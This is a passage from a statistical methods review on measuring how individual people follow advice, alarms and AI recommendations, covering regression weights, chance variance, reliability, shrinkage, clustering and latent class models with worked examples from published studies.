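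If 22% of the students had always adopted the advice and the rest had always declined it, the standard deviation would have been 0.41. If 44% had always split the difference and the rest had always declined, it would have been 0.25. Many of the students must therefore have varied their responses or moved less than halfway. Some of the differences between students came from how often they changed their estimates at all. Students who scored higher on agency, a trait that includes independence and self-reliance, changed theirs less often, but agency scores had almost no relation to how far students moved when they did change them.

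Such differences are fairly stable. Rebholz, Röseler and Groß, in *Assimilation to External Cues*, reanalysed three experiments with 344 participants and found that measures of individual advice taking were highly reliable. Similar measures of anchoring, the pull of a number on people's estimates, had no reliability. A person who gives advice a high weight on some questions therefore tends to do so on others. But this doesn't mean that each person follows a fixed strategy, because reliability could also be high if one person consistently declined 80% of advice and another 40%.

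### Estimating a weight for each person

Rebholz, Biella and Hutter (2024), in *Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena of information sampling*, propose to estimate these personal weights by regression instead of calculating a ratio for every answer. For person *i* and question *j*, the model is

final = ω × advice + (1 − ω) × initial + error

ω = average weight + deviation of person *i* + deviation of question *j*

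Subtracting the initial estimate from both sides gives

final − initial = ω × (advice − initial) + error

The weight is the slope of the line relating how far people move to how far away the advice was. The term for each person makes it possible to compare individuals, and the term for each question keeps questions on which everyone wants help from distorting that comparison.

The slope can differ greatly from the mean of the ratios. Suppose a person moves 2 units towards advice that is 2 units away, and 4 units towards advice that is 40 units away. The ratios are 1.0 and 0.1, so their mean is 0.55, but the slope is only 0.10. Both figures are correct, but the mean counts every answer equally, while the slope depends mostly on what the person does when the disagreement is large.

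A personal slope of 0.30 is still an average. It could belong to someone who always moves 30% of the way to the advice or to someone who adopts the advice fully 30% of the time and otherwise declines it. The errors around the fitted line help to distinguish the two, because the second person's errors grow with the distance of the advice. If the advice is 10 units away, that person's responses fall 3 or 7 units from the line, and if it is 100 units away, they fall 30 or 70 units from it.

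Regression and the dual hurdle model can seem to give conflicting results for the same people. Rebholz (2023) applied the regression to the experiment in which Logg and colleagues compared experts with laypeople. Laypeople gave more weight to algorithms than to human advisors, but experts gave both about the same weight. Yet Himmelstein and Budescu found that experts also adopted algorithmic advice more often than human advice. Both findings could be true if experts also declined algorithmic advice more often. For example, if they adopted 10% of human advice and declined 50%, but adopted 16% of algorithmic advice and declined 56%, their mean weight would be 0.30 for both sources, assuming that compromises fell halfway between their initial estimate and the advice. The difference in how experts weighted the two sources may also have been too small for the regression to detect.

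### Where the ratio breaks down

The weight of advice is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, because the formula divides by zero. This happened in 6.6% of the trials in the study of 191 students and for 2.33% of the answers in *Belief Revision and Delusions*, which compared patients with schizophrenia to a control group. Excluding these answers removes the cases where the person and the advisor agreed completely.

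Close advice causes trouble as well. Under the regression model, the ratio for a single answer equals

ω + error / (advice − initial)

An error of 2 units changes the ratio by 0.05 when the advice is 40 units away, but by 1 when it is 2 units away. Many researchers truncate impossible values, setting anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1. This can create peaks at 0 and 1, the values that are supposed to reveal a strategy.

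Advice can also affect people who give it a weight of 0. In their six experiments on distance, Schultze and colleagues found that when the advice was close to people's own estimates, they often kept those estimates but became more confident in them. The peak at 0 therefore combines people who rejected the advice with people who took it as confirmation.

Truncation had a large effect in an experiment on machine advice described in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024). Eighty-nine people used a slider to estimate the proportions of blue and orange in a display, saw a computer's recommendation on most trials and answered again. They then learned the true proportion. The recommendations were accurate at first, became less accurate for a while and then recovered. The mean weight people gave them fell from 0.57 to 0.32, then rose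 to 0.46.

The weights had peaks at 0 and 1 only after truncation, which moved the 26% of answers outside that range to its ends. Truncation can't explain most of Soll and Larrick's peaks, since only 4.6% of their answers were out of range.

The missing peaks are weaker evidence against all-or-nothing responses than they seem. Love and colleagues attribute many of the impossible values to imprecise mouse movements. Someone who means to keep an estimate of 50 might land on 49.5, which gives a weight of −0.5 if the advice was 51. The same imprecision would blur a real peak at 0 into a wide hump, so some people may well have been rejecting or adopting the advice entirely.

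Love and colleagues then fitted three models to each person's answers. In the first, people moved toward the advice in proportion to its distance from their own answer. In the other two, they moved proportionally more or proportionally less when the advice was far away. The first model fitted best for 63 of the 89 people in the opening phase and for 50 in the final phase. None of the models described a person who switches between declining and adopting advice, and the first model could easily fit such a person best. The main evidence against switching is that Love and colleagues saw little sign of it in plots of individual answers.

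The fits also give little reason to sort these people into lasting types. The same model fit best in both phases for 40 of the 89, and chance alone would produce about 41 such matches if the best models in the two phases were unrelated.

How researchers handle advice close to the first forecast can also change the reported weight. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) studied forecasters who received advice from a personal AI, an "enterprise AI" or a human expert. The regression weight for the personal AI was 0.55, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.36 to 0.70. The mean weight of advice was 0.41, after the researchers left out advice within five units of the first forecast and truncated the remaining values. One possible reason for the gap is that people gave more weight to distant advice, which has more influence on a regression estimate.

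When forecasters saw both AIs' recommendations, the regression weights were 0.35 on their own first forecast, 0.37 on the enterprise AI's and 0.28 on the personal AI's. These weights could come from people who each blend the three forecasts almost equally, or from a group in which 35% keep their own forecast, 37% adopt the enterprise AI's and 28% adopt the personal AI's.

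## Telling real differences between operators from chance

Individual compliance rates can reveal differences between operators that an average hides, but they can also differ by chance. Suppose that each of 41 operators has a 70% chance of following each recommendation from an aid, and that each receives ten recommendations. On average, about one operator will follow all ten and two will follow four or fewer. A researcher who plotted the 41 rates might conclude that one operator trusts the aid too much and two are sceptical of it, although all 41 have the same true rate.

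### How much spread chance produces

If all operators have the same true rate μ, receive *n* recommendations each and make every decision independently, the standard deviation of their observed rates will be about

√(μ(1 − μ) / *n*)

With a true rate of 70%, this is 0.14 for ten recommendations, 0.08 for 30 and 0.05 for 100. To test whether a group of *N* operators varies more than this, researchers can compare the variance of the observed rates, *s*², with the variance that chance would produce:

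χ² = (*N* − 1) × *s*² / [μ(1 − μ) / *n*]

If all operators have the same true compliance rate, this statistic will be close to *N* − 1 on average. A much larger value means that their observed rates vary more than chance alone would explain, but it does not measure how much the true rates differ. Researchers measure that with the between-operator variance, τ², which is the variance of the true rates.

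An operator with a true rate of *p* has a chance variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. The group's average of *p*(1 − *p*) is μ(1 − μ) − τ², so

*s*² = τ² + [μ(1 − μ) − τ²] / *n*

and solving for τ² gives

τ² = (*s*² − μ(1 − μ)/*n*) / (1 − 1/*n*)

The numerator alone would be slightly too small, because operators who nearly always or nearly never follow the aid vary less by chance than those who follow it about half the time. The division corrects for this. With only one recommendation per operator, the denominator is zero and the formula is undefined, since a single decision can't show whether an operator is consistent.

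### The last quarter of the alarm study

In the last 25 trials of Schuler and Yang's experiment, the 41 students' blind compliance averaged 0.54, with a standard deviation of 0.46. Each student received about 7.5 alarms in those trials, a quarter of the session's 30. Schuler and Yang did not separate real differences between students from chance, but their published figures are enough to do so.

Chance alone would give a standard deviation of √(0.54 × 0.46 / 7.5) = 0.18. The test statistic is about 256, when identical students would average 40 and exceed 56 only one time in twenty. The between-operator variance is

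τ² = (0.2116 − 0.0331) / (1 − 1/7.5) = 0.206

so the true rates have a standard deviation of about 0.45. Using seven or eight alarms in the formula instead of 7.5 barely changes this. Chance therefore explains very little of the spread, even though each student's rate rests on so few alarms.

The same calculation for the first quarter, with a mean of 0.29 and a standard deviation of 0.36, gives a true standard deviation of 0.34. The true variance later rose from 57% to 83% of the largest value possible at the group's mean, so the students' compliance rates did grow further apart. Part of the increase in standard deviation could still reflect the mean moving closer to 0.5, where rates have more room to vary.

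To go from a variance to a whole distribution, researchers often use the beta-binomial model. It assumes that each operator's true rate comes from a beta distribution and that the operator then follows recommendations at random at that rate. *Estimating Epidemic Rate Parameters* (2026), a paper on disease statistics, gives the variance of the resulting counts as

*n*μ(1 − μ)[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

Here ρ is 0 if all operators have the same rate and approaches 1 as they split into those who always follow and those who never do. It equals τ² / [μ(1 − μ)], the share of the largest possible variance, so it is 0.83 for the last quarter. The two parameters of the beta distribution are then

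α = μ(1/ρ − 1) = 0.11 and β = (1 − μ)(1/ρ − 1) = 0.09

When both parameters are below 1, the distribution is U-shaped, with most operators near 0 or 1 and few in between. This distribution predicts that about 18 of the 41 students would comply blindly with over 90% of their alarms, 15 with under 10%, and eight or nine with between 10% and 90%. The actual counts were 16, 15 and 10. This agreement gives the model some support, but almost any model with a standard deviation this large would put most students at the extremes.

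A student who matched by complying with a random 70% of alarms would pass the 90% cutoff only by complying with every alarm, which has a probability of 8% with seven alarms and 6% with eight. If all 41 students matched this way, about three would pass by chance, but 16 did. Almost none would fall below 10%, so the 15 students who did were not matching blindly either, though many of them were probably checking the photographs.

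The binomial formula assumes that decisions are independent, but real operators may comply in phases. Someone who complies with every alarm for an hour and then ignores every alarm for an hour will look extreme in any short session. A group of such people would show a large between-operator variance in that session even if they all had the same compliance rate over a month. A single session therefore can't show whether the differences between operators last.

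### Regression with a term for each operator

The beta-binomial model estimates how widely operators vary, but in its simple form it treats all recommendations alike. A multilevel logistic regression can also include features of each recommendation. For operator *i* and case *j*, let *p* be the probability of following the aid, and let *right* be 1 if the recommendation is correct and 0 if it is wrong. One version of the model is

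log[*p* / (1 − *p*)] = *b*₀ + *u*ᵢ + (*b*₁ + *v*ᵢ) × *right* + *c*ⱼ

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of following. Each term on the right answers a different question:

- *b*₀ is the typical operator's willingness to follow a wrong recommendation.
- *u*ᵢ is how much more or less willing operator *i* is.
- *b*₁ is how much more readily the typical operator follows a right recommendation, so it measures discrimination.
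- *v*ᵢ is how much operator *i*'s discrimination differs from that.
- *c*ⱼ is how tempting the recommendation is in case *j*, whoever receives it.

The model estimates how much *u*, *v* and *c* each vary across operators, as a standard deviation. If *u* varies a lot and *v* hardly at all, operators differ in how often they follow the AI's recommendations but very little in how well they tell good advice from bad.

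Because the model works with odds, two operators with the same discrimination can show different gaps in percentages. Suppose *b*₀ is 0 and *b*₁ is 1.4. The typical operator then follows 50% of wrong recommendations and 80% of right ones. An operator with the same discrimination but a *u* of 1 follows 73% and 92%. The second operator's gap is 19 points rather than 30 only because both rates are closer to 100%.

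The slope can also describe change over time. Schuler and Yang used a linear model in which each student had a separate starting level and slope across quarters. They report an average slope of 0.09, meaning that blind compliance rose by nine percentage points per quarter, but not how much the slopes varied. Reporting that variation would have helped show whether most students changed gradually or only some changed a lot. A linear model also fits rates like these poorly because it can predict values below 0 and above 1.

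An AI aid can change how much operators differ from one another. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* analyses the accuracy of people who worked with one of three versions of an AI, and estimates the variation between people separately for each version. A model with a single standard deviation for all versions would miss the effect of an aid that made people's accuracy vary more without changing the average.

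However, the settings in that analysis would not suit the alarm data. Its starting assumption for each standard deviation favours small values, with a mean of 0.5 on the log-odds scale. But if the students' log-odds followed a bell curve, the standard deviation would have to be about 7 for only ten of 41 students to fall between 10% and 90%. Few people in such a group would also resemble the "typical operator" described by *b*₀ and *b*₁.

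*Accounting for overdispersion and clustering in binomial data from N-of-1 trials* (2026) compares two methods for analysing medical trials in which the same patient tries each treatment several times. One allows for extra variance when pooling patients' results, and the other also models how repeated observations group within patients. Testing whether operators differ more than chance would explain requires only the allowance for extra variance, while identifying which operators can tell good recommendations from bad ones requires a model with terms for individuals.

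### Why the cases matter too

Leaving out the case term *c*ⱼ can create apparent differences between operators or hide real ones. Suppose all operators behave identically, following 95% of recommendations that look plausible and 45% of those that look doubtful. If one operator happens to receive only plausible recommendations and another only doubtful ones, their rates will be 95% and 45% solely because their cases differed.

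If each operator instead receives exactly ten of each kind, chance produces less spread than the binomial formula predicts. The standard deviation of the observed rates is

√[(10 × 0.95 × 0.05 + 10 × 0.45 × 0.55) / 20²] = 0.086

while the formula gives 0.102 for a mean of 70% and 20 recommendations. A researcher who subtracted the larger figure would remove too much and underestimate the real differences between operators.

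*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* shows how much cases can matter. In it, 240 people each judged whether 16 used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI that was right on 12 of them. A regression predicting whether their final answers were correct included a term for each person and each car listing. On the log-odds scale, the standard deviation of these terms was 0.929 across listings but only 0.0004 across people. In the baseline condition, people had about a 64% chance of judging an average listing correctly, compared with 82% for a listing one standard deviation easier and 42% for one that was one standard deviation harder.

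A simpler calculation also indicates that these people barely differed. Across the sample, they followed right advice 72% of the time and rejected wrong advice 39% of the time. If everyone had exactly those chances, individual accuracy would have a standard deviation of 0.114. The observed standard deviation was 0.115.

This result concerns accuracy, which is not very sensitive to differences in how often people follow the AI. With an AI that is right 75% of the time, an operator who follows ten points more often at random gains only five points of accuracy. True following rates could therefore have had a standard deviation of several points without visibly affecting the spread in accuracy. They could have varied even more if the people who rejected more advice were also better at choosing which advice to reject. But if people had followed the AI at random and their true following rates had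 a standard deviation of 0.20, accuracy would have had a standard deviation of about 0.14, noticeably more than was observed.

A mixture in pooled data might come from different kinds of stimuli or different kinds of people, so researchers can mistake differences between cases for differences between people. *Using a multinomial tree model for detecting mixtures in perceptual detection* (Chechile, 2014) gives this ambiguity as a reason to analyse individuals separately.

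### Improving individual estimates by shrinkage

An operator who follows ten recommendations out of ten has probably had some luck. Shrinkage corrects for this by pulling each observed rate towards the group mean:

adjusted rate = *R* × observed rate + (1 − *R*) × μ, where *R* = τ² / *s*²

Here *R* is the share of the observed variance that reflects real differences between operators. If a group has a mean of 70% and a true standard deviation of 10 percentage points, *R* is one third when each operator receives ten recommendations. The operator who followed all ten would get an adjusted rate of 80%, and one who followed four would get 60%. Among the 41 students in the last quarter, *R* is 0.97, so the adjustment would change almost nothing.

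Chechile tested a related method, which shifts every individual estimate by the same amount so that their average equals the estimate from pooled data. The simulation had 90 observers who tried to detect targets, with 20 trials with a target and 20 without. Because the observers' true abilities were known, Chechile could measure the error in the estimates directly. The adjustment reduced it by 17%.

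Both methods assume that the group is informative about its members. For shrinkage towards a single mean, this assumption fails if the operators form separate clusters. Suppose half of them follow 90% of recommendations and half follow 50%. The mean is 70% and the true standard deviation is 0.20. An operator who follows seven recommendations out of ten gets an adjusted rate of 70%, although no operator has a true rate of 70%. That operator is about twice as likely to belong to the 50% cluster as to the 90% cluster.

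Adjusted rates also vary less than the true ones. With ten recommendations per operator in this group, their standard deviation would be about 0.17 instead of 0.20. A histogram of adjusted rates can therefore make two clusters look like one. To estimate the shape of the distribution of true rates, researchers should use a model that allows more than one peak.

### Whether a measure can rank individuals

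The ratio *R* is a form of reliability, here meaning how consistently a measure ranks people. Researchers usually estimate it in one of two ways. For split-half reliability, they divide each person's trials into two sets, such as odd and even trials, and correlate the two scores. Each score uses only half the data, so they adjust the correlation *r* upwards with the Spearman–Brown formula, 2*r*/(1 + *r*). A correlation of 0.50 between halves becomes 0.67 for the full set. For retest reliability, they measure the same people again on another day and correlate the two sets of scores.

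Retest studies commonly report an intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the variance between people divided by the sum of the variance between people, the variance between sessions and the error variance. It is close to 1 if people differ widely and each person's score stays the same across sessions. It is low if scores are noisy, but also if people are too similar to rank.

The second cause leads to what psychologists call the reliability paradox. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, tested students twice, three weeks apart, on seven well-known laboratory tasks. In the Stroop task, people name the colour of a word's letters and take longer if the word spells a different colour. Almost every experiment reproduces this delay, but the size of a person's delay had an ICC of only 0.60 in one sample and 0.66 in another. For the flanker task, in which people respond to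 an arrow while ignoring the arrows around it, the ICCs were 0.40 and 0.57. One effect on how quickly people recognise large and small letters had an ICC of zero, although it appeared clearly in the group each time.

An average effect is easiest to detect when everyone shows it to about the same degree, but that similarity makes people hard to rank. By contrast, few students in the alarm study had blind compliance near the mean of 0.54, and they differed so much that even seven or eight alarms are enough to rank them well for that quarter.

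Hedge and colleagues also found that differences between two scores were usually less reliable than the scores themselves. In the first flanker sample, response times had ICCs of 0.66 to 0.74, while the delay calculated by subtracting one response time from another had an ICC of 0.40. Subtraction removes much of what distinguishes people, such as their general speed, and keeps the noise from both scores. *The applicability of a cueing paradigm to study individual differences* reports a similar gap for a test of visual attention. Over two weeks, people's accuracy and speed in each condition had test-retest correlations above 0.6, but the slopes measuring each person's attentional gradient in the condition with valid cues had a correlation of only 0.27.

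Discrimination is also a difference score, the rate at which someone follows right recommendations minus the rate at which they follow wrong ones. In the used-car experiment, people followed 72% of right advice and 61% of wrong advice, an average difference of 11 points. Each person received 12 right and four wrong recommendations, so chance alone would give individual scores a standard deviation of 28 points. The experiment therefore provides quite a good estimate of the group's discrimination but almost no information about any one person's.

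Low reliability also weakens correlations with other measures. In the usual formula,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

If following rates have a reliability of 0.33 and a personality questionnaire has 0.80, a true correlation of 0.50 between them will appear as about 0.26. Two measures of impulse control in Hedge and colleagues' data correlated at 0.52, and correcting for unreliability raised the figure to 0.90. *Clarifying the reliability paradox* adds that low reliability also affects comparisons between groups. If researchers compare trained and untrained operators, noise in individual rates makes the difference between the groups look smaller relative to the spread within them.

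### Do people follow advice consistently from week to week?

Repeated tests of reliance on AI or alarms would show whether an operator's strategy lasts, but the closest retest data concern advice from people. In *Test-retest reliability of behavioral and computational measures of advice taking under volatility*, Karvelis, Hauke and colleagues (2024) tested 39 healthy adults twice, two weeks apart. On each of 153 trials, participants bet on one of two colours after seeing a pie chart of the true chances and a video of an adviser recommending a colour. The adviser was consistently helpful at first, then switched rapidly between helping and misleading.

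The share of trials on which people followed the adviser had an ICC below 0.5, which Karvelis and colleagues class as poor. Accuracy had a somewhat higher ICC of 0.61. People followed the advice more often in the second session, but this shift hardly affected the ICC. Karvelis and colleagues suspect that much of the remaining change came from temporary states such as mood or motivation, although they did not measure these. People may also have changed strategy after learning how the task worked.

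To see how much of the low agreement between sessions was measurement noise, the study simulated 39 participants with known characteristics and tried to estimate those characteristics from the simulated choices. One characteristic was the weight a person gave to the adviser relative to the pie chart. Estimates of this weight matched the true values much better than estimates from different real sessions matched each other, so people probably did change how much they relied on the adviser.

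This is weak evidence about operators with a stable aid, because the sample was small and an adviser whose honesty keeps changing gives people good reason to change their behaviour. Reliability was better in a task with numerical advice. In *Unleashing the BEAST* (2019), people estimated the number of animals in a picture, saw someone else's estimate and revised their own. How much they adjusted had "considerable" retest reliability over nine months, although the test takes only about five minutes. One likely reason is that a revised number carries more information than a yes or no. Karvelis and colleagues also suggest collecting more informative responses to improve such tasks.

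In the alarm study, some students changed strategy within a session. Four of the 41 complied blindly with over 90% of alarms in the first quarter of the session and 16 did in the last, so at least 12 changed category. Measures of strategy can therefore be highly reliable within a quarter even when strategies change substantially soon afterwards.

### How many recommendations each operator needs

The number depends on how much the operators really differ. The table assumes a mean following rate of 70%. The third column shows how many probability matchers would reach the 90% cutoff by luck.

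| Recommendations per operator | Standard deviation from chance | Matchers who look extreme | Reliability if true SD is 0.10 | Reliability if true SD is 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.20 | 17% | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 15% | 0.33 | 0.70 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 4% | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| 30 | 0.08 | 1% | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| 80 | 0.05 | under 0.01% | 0.80 | 0.95 |

For a reliability of 0.80, a common target for ranking people, a study needs about 17 recommendations per operator if the standard deviation of operators' true compliance rates is 0.20, about 80 if it is 0.10, and more than 300 if it is 0.05. Estimating a single operator's rate to within about ten points, with 95% confidence, also takes around 80 recommendations.

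Matchers are especially hard to identify from a small number of alarms. Schuler's proposed test counts operators as matchers if their compliance rate is within ten points of the PPV. A true matcher at 70% would pass only 32% of the time with seven alarms, 55% with eight, and about 84% with 30. A short session can therefore show that many operators are extreme, but not that few are matchers.

These numbers refer only to the recommendations used in the measure, which may be a small part of the total. An over-reliance score, for example, uses only the trials where the advice is wrong. An aid that is right 93% of the time makes about seven mistakes in 100 trials, so a person's over-reliance score over those trials is roughly as noisy as a following rate based on seven trials.

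Better tasks can reduce the number of trials needed. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* describes redesigned versions of the flanker and Stroop tasks that ranked people reliably with fewer than 100 trials each. But stable measures of individuals may require more than one session, according to *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks*, which used several days of tests from more than 250 people.

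Researchers who only want to estimate how much operators vary (τ²) can recruit more people and give each one fewer recommendations, because errors in the individual rates partly cancel in that estimate. To identify which operators follow the AI too often, they need to give each operator enough recommendations to estimate that person's rate reliably.

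## Sorting operators into strategies and testing whether the groups are real

Operators can differ by far more than chance without falling into groups. For example, their rates of following the AI might range smoothly from 10% to 95%. They would form two groups if half had rates near 10% and half near 95%, with nobody in between. Researchers sort operators into strategies using fixed cutoffs, cluster analysis, latent class models or cognitive models fitted to each person. Methods later in this list assume more about how people decide and need more data from each operator.

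### Fixed cutoffs

To apply a cutoff rule, the researcher calculates each operator's rate, compares it with a limit chosen in advance, such as the 90% limit in the alarm experiments, and counts the people on each side. The rule is easy to repeat in other studies, but it gives a count whatever the shape of the distribution. If true rates were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, 20% of operators would still have a rate above 90% or below 10%.

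Moving the cutoffs helps to show whether the groups are real. In the even spread, the share of "extreme" operators doubles to 40% with limits of 80% and 20%, and halves to 10% with limits of 95% and 5%. In a group where every operator either always or never follows the AI, the share stays at 100%.

Cutoffs also leave a remainder that is easily mistaken for a group. In one driving-simulator experiment, 16 people each made five drives, one without automation and four in which they could switch it on and off. Researchers classed three drivers as high-performing because all five of their scores were above 400, and two as low-performing because all five were below 300. They called the other 11 the "medium" group, although their scores ranged from 0 to 600. The operators between 10% and 90% in an alarm study are similarly mixed, and can include matchers, people who check some alarms, and people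 who changed strategy halfway through.

### Recording how operators reach a decision

An operator who checks every recommendation can have the same compliance rate as one who follows recommendations at random, so no cutoff on that rate can separate them. To tell them apart, researchers need a record of what happened before the decision. The most direct record is whether the operator opened the evidence, which is easy to log when the evidence is on a separate display.

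Response times help when there is no such log. If the evidence takes half a second to appear, an operator who answers sooner cannot have looked at it. Slow answers are harder to interpret, because the operator may have been checking, hesitating or doing something else. The order of looking also matters, because an operator who studies the evidence before seeing the recommendation may already have an answer. Their agreement with the aid is then a weaker sign of deference.

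Drift-diffusion models use both choices and response times. They assume that evidence builds up at some rate until it reaches a boundary and triggers a response. A person can answer slowly because the evidence is weak or because they are cautious and set a more distant boundary, and these two causes produce different patterns of choices and response times. *A race to belief* (2025) applies such a model to students choosing between AI and human informants. It fits all the students jointly, which makes the individual estimates more precise than fitting each student separately would.

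In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) logged clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pasting while 77 people solved a quiz, summarised an article and planned a trip with a chatbot. They had planted plausible errors in the chatbot's answers, and measured overreliance by the extent to which those errors appeared in people's final work. They then clustered similar stretches of activity and found five patterns related to overreliance. People who relied less on the chatbot read the task carefully at the start and edited text after pasting it, while those who relied more skipped the reading, copied whole sections and kept going back to the chatbot's answer.

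Some of the heavy reliers hesitated and asked the chatbot follow-up questions, then accepted the false information anyway. Counting every follow-up question as a check would put these people in the wrong group. The time limit also made the chatbot necessary, so participants probably copied more than they would in ordinary work. The clusters consist of stretches of activity, so one person can show several of the patterns.

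### Cluster analysis

Cluster analysis sorts people by several features at once, without cutoffs. In its most common form, k-means, the researcher chooses the features and the number of groups, *k*. The algorithm starts with *k* provisional centres, assigns each person to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its members and repeats these steps until nobody changes group. The algorithm puts everyone in a group, including people halfway between two centres.

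K-means always returns *k* groups, even when the data form a continuum. If following rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100% and *k* is three, the boundaries fall at 33% and 67% and the centres at 17%, 50% and 83%. Calling these groups sceptics, moderates and believers would wrongly suggest three distinct strategies.

The usual methods for choosing *k* don't solve this problem. The elbow rule looks at how much variance remains within the groups and stops where adding another group no longer reduces it much. For the even spread, the remaining variance is 1/*k*² of the total:

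| Number of groups | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance left within groups | 100% | 25% | 11% | 6% | 4% |

Most people would see an elbow at two or three groups. The silhouette score compares each person's distance from their own group with their distance from the nearest other group. Cutting the even spread into two halves gives a fairly high score of 0.63, where the maximum is 1. The score cannot be used to show that a single group fits best, because calculating it requires at least two.

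Hernandez, Canlas and colleagues (2025) used both indices in *Trust, Usefulness, and Dependency on AI in Programming*, a survey of 508 first-year programming students in the Philippines. They used hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly merges the most similar people or groups. The silhouette score was highest at two groups, while the elbow rule gave four. They kept four, which they considered the best balance between compactness and interpretability.

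The four profiles differ mainly in how many hours a week the students used AI tools, with averages of about 3, 11, 25 and 49. Average ratings of the tools' usefulness ranged only from 2.75 to 3.54 on a five-point scale, with standard deviations of 0.5 to 0.9 within profiles. Hours ran from 1 to 50, so they would dominate any measure of distance between students unless the researchers rescaled them, which the paper doesn't mention. The profiles are probably just bands of weekly use. The published averages imply that roughly 450 students were in one profile and only about 42, 12 and 4 were in the others. Dependency on AI did not differ significantly between profiles (p = 0.348), but with groups as small as 12 and 4, the test was unlikely to detect a difference.

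The conclusions about groups are more cautious in two small studies from 2026. In *Nonslop*, Edwards and Togelius (2026) analysed a writing game that penalised players for using words an AI had suggested. They used k-means to sort 74 players, most of whom had submitted only one or two responses, into three groups by number of responses, average response length and total attempts to use suggested words. This gave 54 "minimalists", 12 "selective adopters" and 8 "active adopters". Edwards and Togelius had too little data to see whether players changed over time, so they interpret the groups as strategies for playing the game, not as fixed traits.

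The selective adopters and minimalists might well have merged into one group if the feature had been attempts per word. Selective adopters made far more attempts than minimalists, 2.08 each compared with 0.28, but they also wrote far more. The group averages work out at about 1.6 attempts per 100 words for selective adopters and 1.4 for minimalists, compared with 5.7 for active adopters.

In *Critical Thinking in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Bari, Islam and colleagues (2026) divided 22 people into three groups: over-reliant users, mixed-strategy users and balanced support-seekers. They call the groups "exploratory rather than definitive", which is right for such a small sample.

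### Clusters in how trust changes

The best-known clusters in automation research come from X. Jessie Yang and colleagues, who group people by how their trust changes with experience. In *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, Chung and Yang (2024) had 130 people do the tracking and threat-detection tasks from the Michigan alarm experiments, with an aid that was right on 62% to 70% of trials. Participants rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 1 after each of 100 trials.

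Chung and Yang then fitted a model to each person's ratings. After *s* successes and *f* failures of the aid, the model predicts

trust = (α₀ + *s* × *w*ₛ) / (α₀ + *s* × *w*ₛ + β₀ + *f* × *w*f)

Here α₀ and β₀ are the person's good and bad experience with automation before the study, and *w*ₛ and *w*f are the weights the person gives to each new success and failure. The clustering used the person's average trust on a logarithmic scale and the typical error of the model's predictions. The elbow rule suggested three groups. The table shows typical trust converted back from logarithms, with standard deviations in brackets.

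| | Bayesian decision makers | Disbelievers | Oscillators |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 91 | 25 | 14 |
| Typical trust | 0.57 | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| Model error | 0.057 | 0.064 | 0.243 |
| Blind following | 0.42 (0.30) | 0.18 (0.22) | 0.40 (0.22) |
| Cross-checking | 0.51 (0.35) | 0.78 (0.28) | 0.54 (0.27) |

The features don't fully justify the group names. Oscillators are people whose ratings the model predicts badly. Their trust may swing erratically, as the name implies, or it may follow a regular rule that the model leaves out, such as reacting mainly to the aid's latest success or failure. A good fit also doesn't require much Bayesian updating. With the average parameters of the 91 Bayesian decision makers, trust starts at 0.64 and ends at 0.66 after 100 trials with an aid that is right 66% of the time. Averaged parameters may not describe any individual, but someone who hardly moved the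 slider would also be classed as a Bayesian decision maker.

The trust groups also don't correspond to strategies. Disbelievers checked more and followed blindly less, but judging by the reported test statistic, group membership explains only about 11% of the variance in blind following. Among the Bayesian decision makers, the largest trust group, cross-checking had a standard deviation of 0.35, whereas an even spread from 0 to 1 would give 0.29. This group must therefore contain both people who check nearly everything and people who check very little.

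### Latent classes and mixture models

K-means puts each person in one group with no measure of doubt. Latent class models treat group membership as something unobserved and estimate its probability. The data are each person's answers or decisions. The researcher chooses the number of classes, and the model assumes that everyone in a class has the same probability of each response. An algorithm then alternates between estimating how likely each person is to belong to each class and updating the classes to fit those estimates. The output is each class's size and response probabilities, and for each person

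P(class *k* given the record) = *w*ₖ*L*ₖ / (*w*₁*L*₁ + *w*₂*L*₂ + …)

where *w*ₖ is the size of class *k* and *L*ₖ is the probability that a member of it would produce this record.

Suppose that operators fall into three equally large classes, which follow 95%, 70% and 5% of alarms, and that one operator follows nine out of ten. The probability of this result is 0.315 for someone in the 95% class, 0.121 for someone in the 70% class and close to zero for someone in the 5% class. The operator therefore has a 72% chance of being in the 95% class and a 28% chance of being in the 70% class. A cutoff or k-means would assign the operator to one class without showing this uncertainty.

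To choose the number of classes, researchers usually compare models by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

BIC = (number of parameters) × ln(sample size) − 2 × ln(likelihood)

A lower BIC is better, so an extra class has to improve the fit by more than the penalty for its added parameters. Other criteria use different penalties and often support a different number of classes. In *Latent Class Analysis of Digital Content Use Contexts in AI-Generated Synthetic Personas* (2026), BIC supported four classes and another criterion, AIC, supported five. A likelihood test supported every added class, so it didn't help choose between them. The fifth class contained 0.8% of the sample and mostly split an existing class in two, so the final model had four. In *Advancing clustering methods in physics education research* (2025), most indices supported three classes, but one slightly favoured two.

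Repeated values can also produce a class that isn't real. Many mixture models assume that scores within a class follow a bell curve, whose peak grows taller without limit as the curve narrows. With a standard deviation of 0.001, the peak is 500 times as high as with a standard deviation of 0.5, so a class centred on one common score can greatly improve the fit. In *Personal preference or system role?* (2026), a survey of electric vehicle users, a five-group model seemed best only because one group had collapsed onto a single usefulness score, with a standard deviation of 0.001. The main analysis therefore modelled the individual survey answers instead and found four classes.

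Following rates are especially prone to this. An operator who receives seven alarms can have only one of eight rates, and many operators will have exactly 0% or 100%. Modeling the underlying counts is safer than fitting a mixture of bell curves to the rates.

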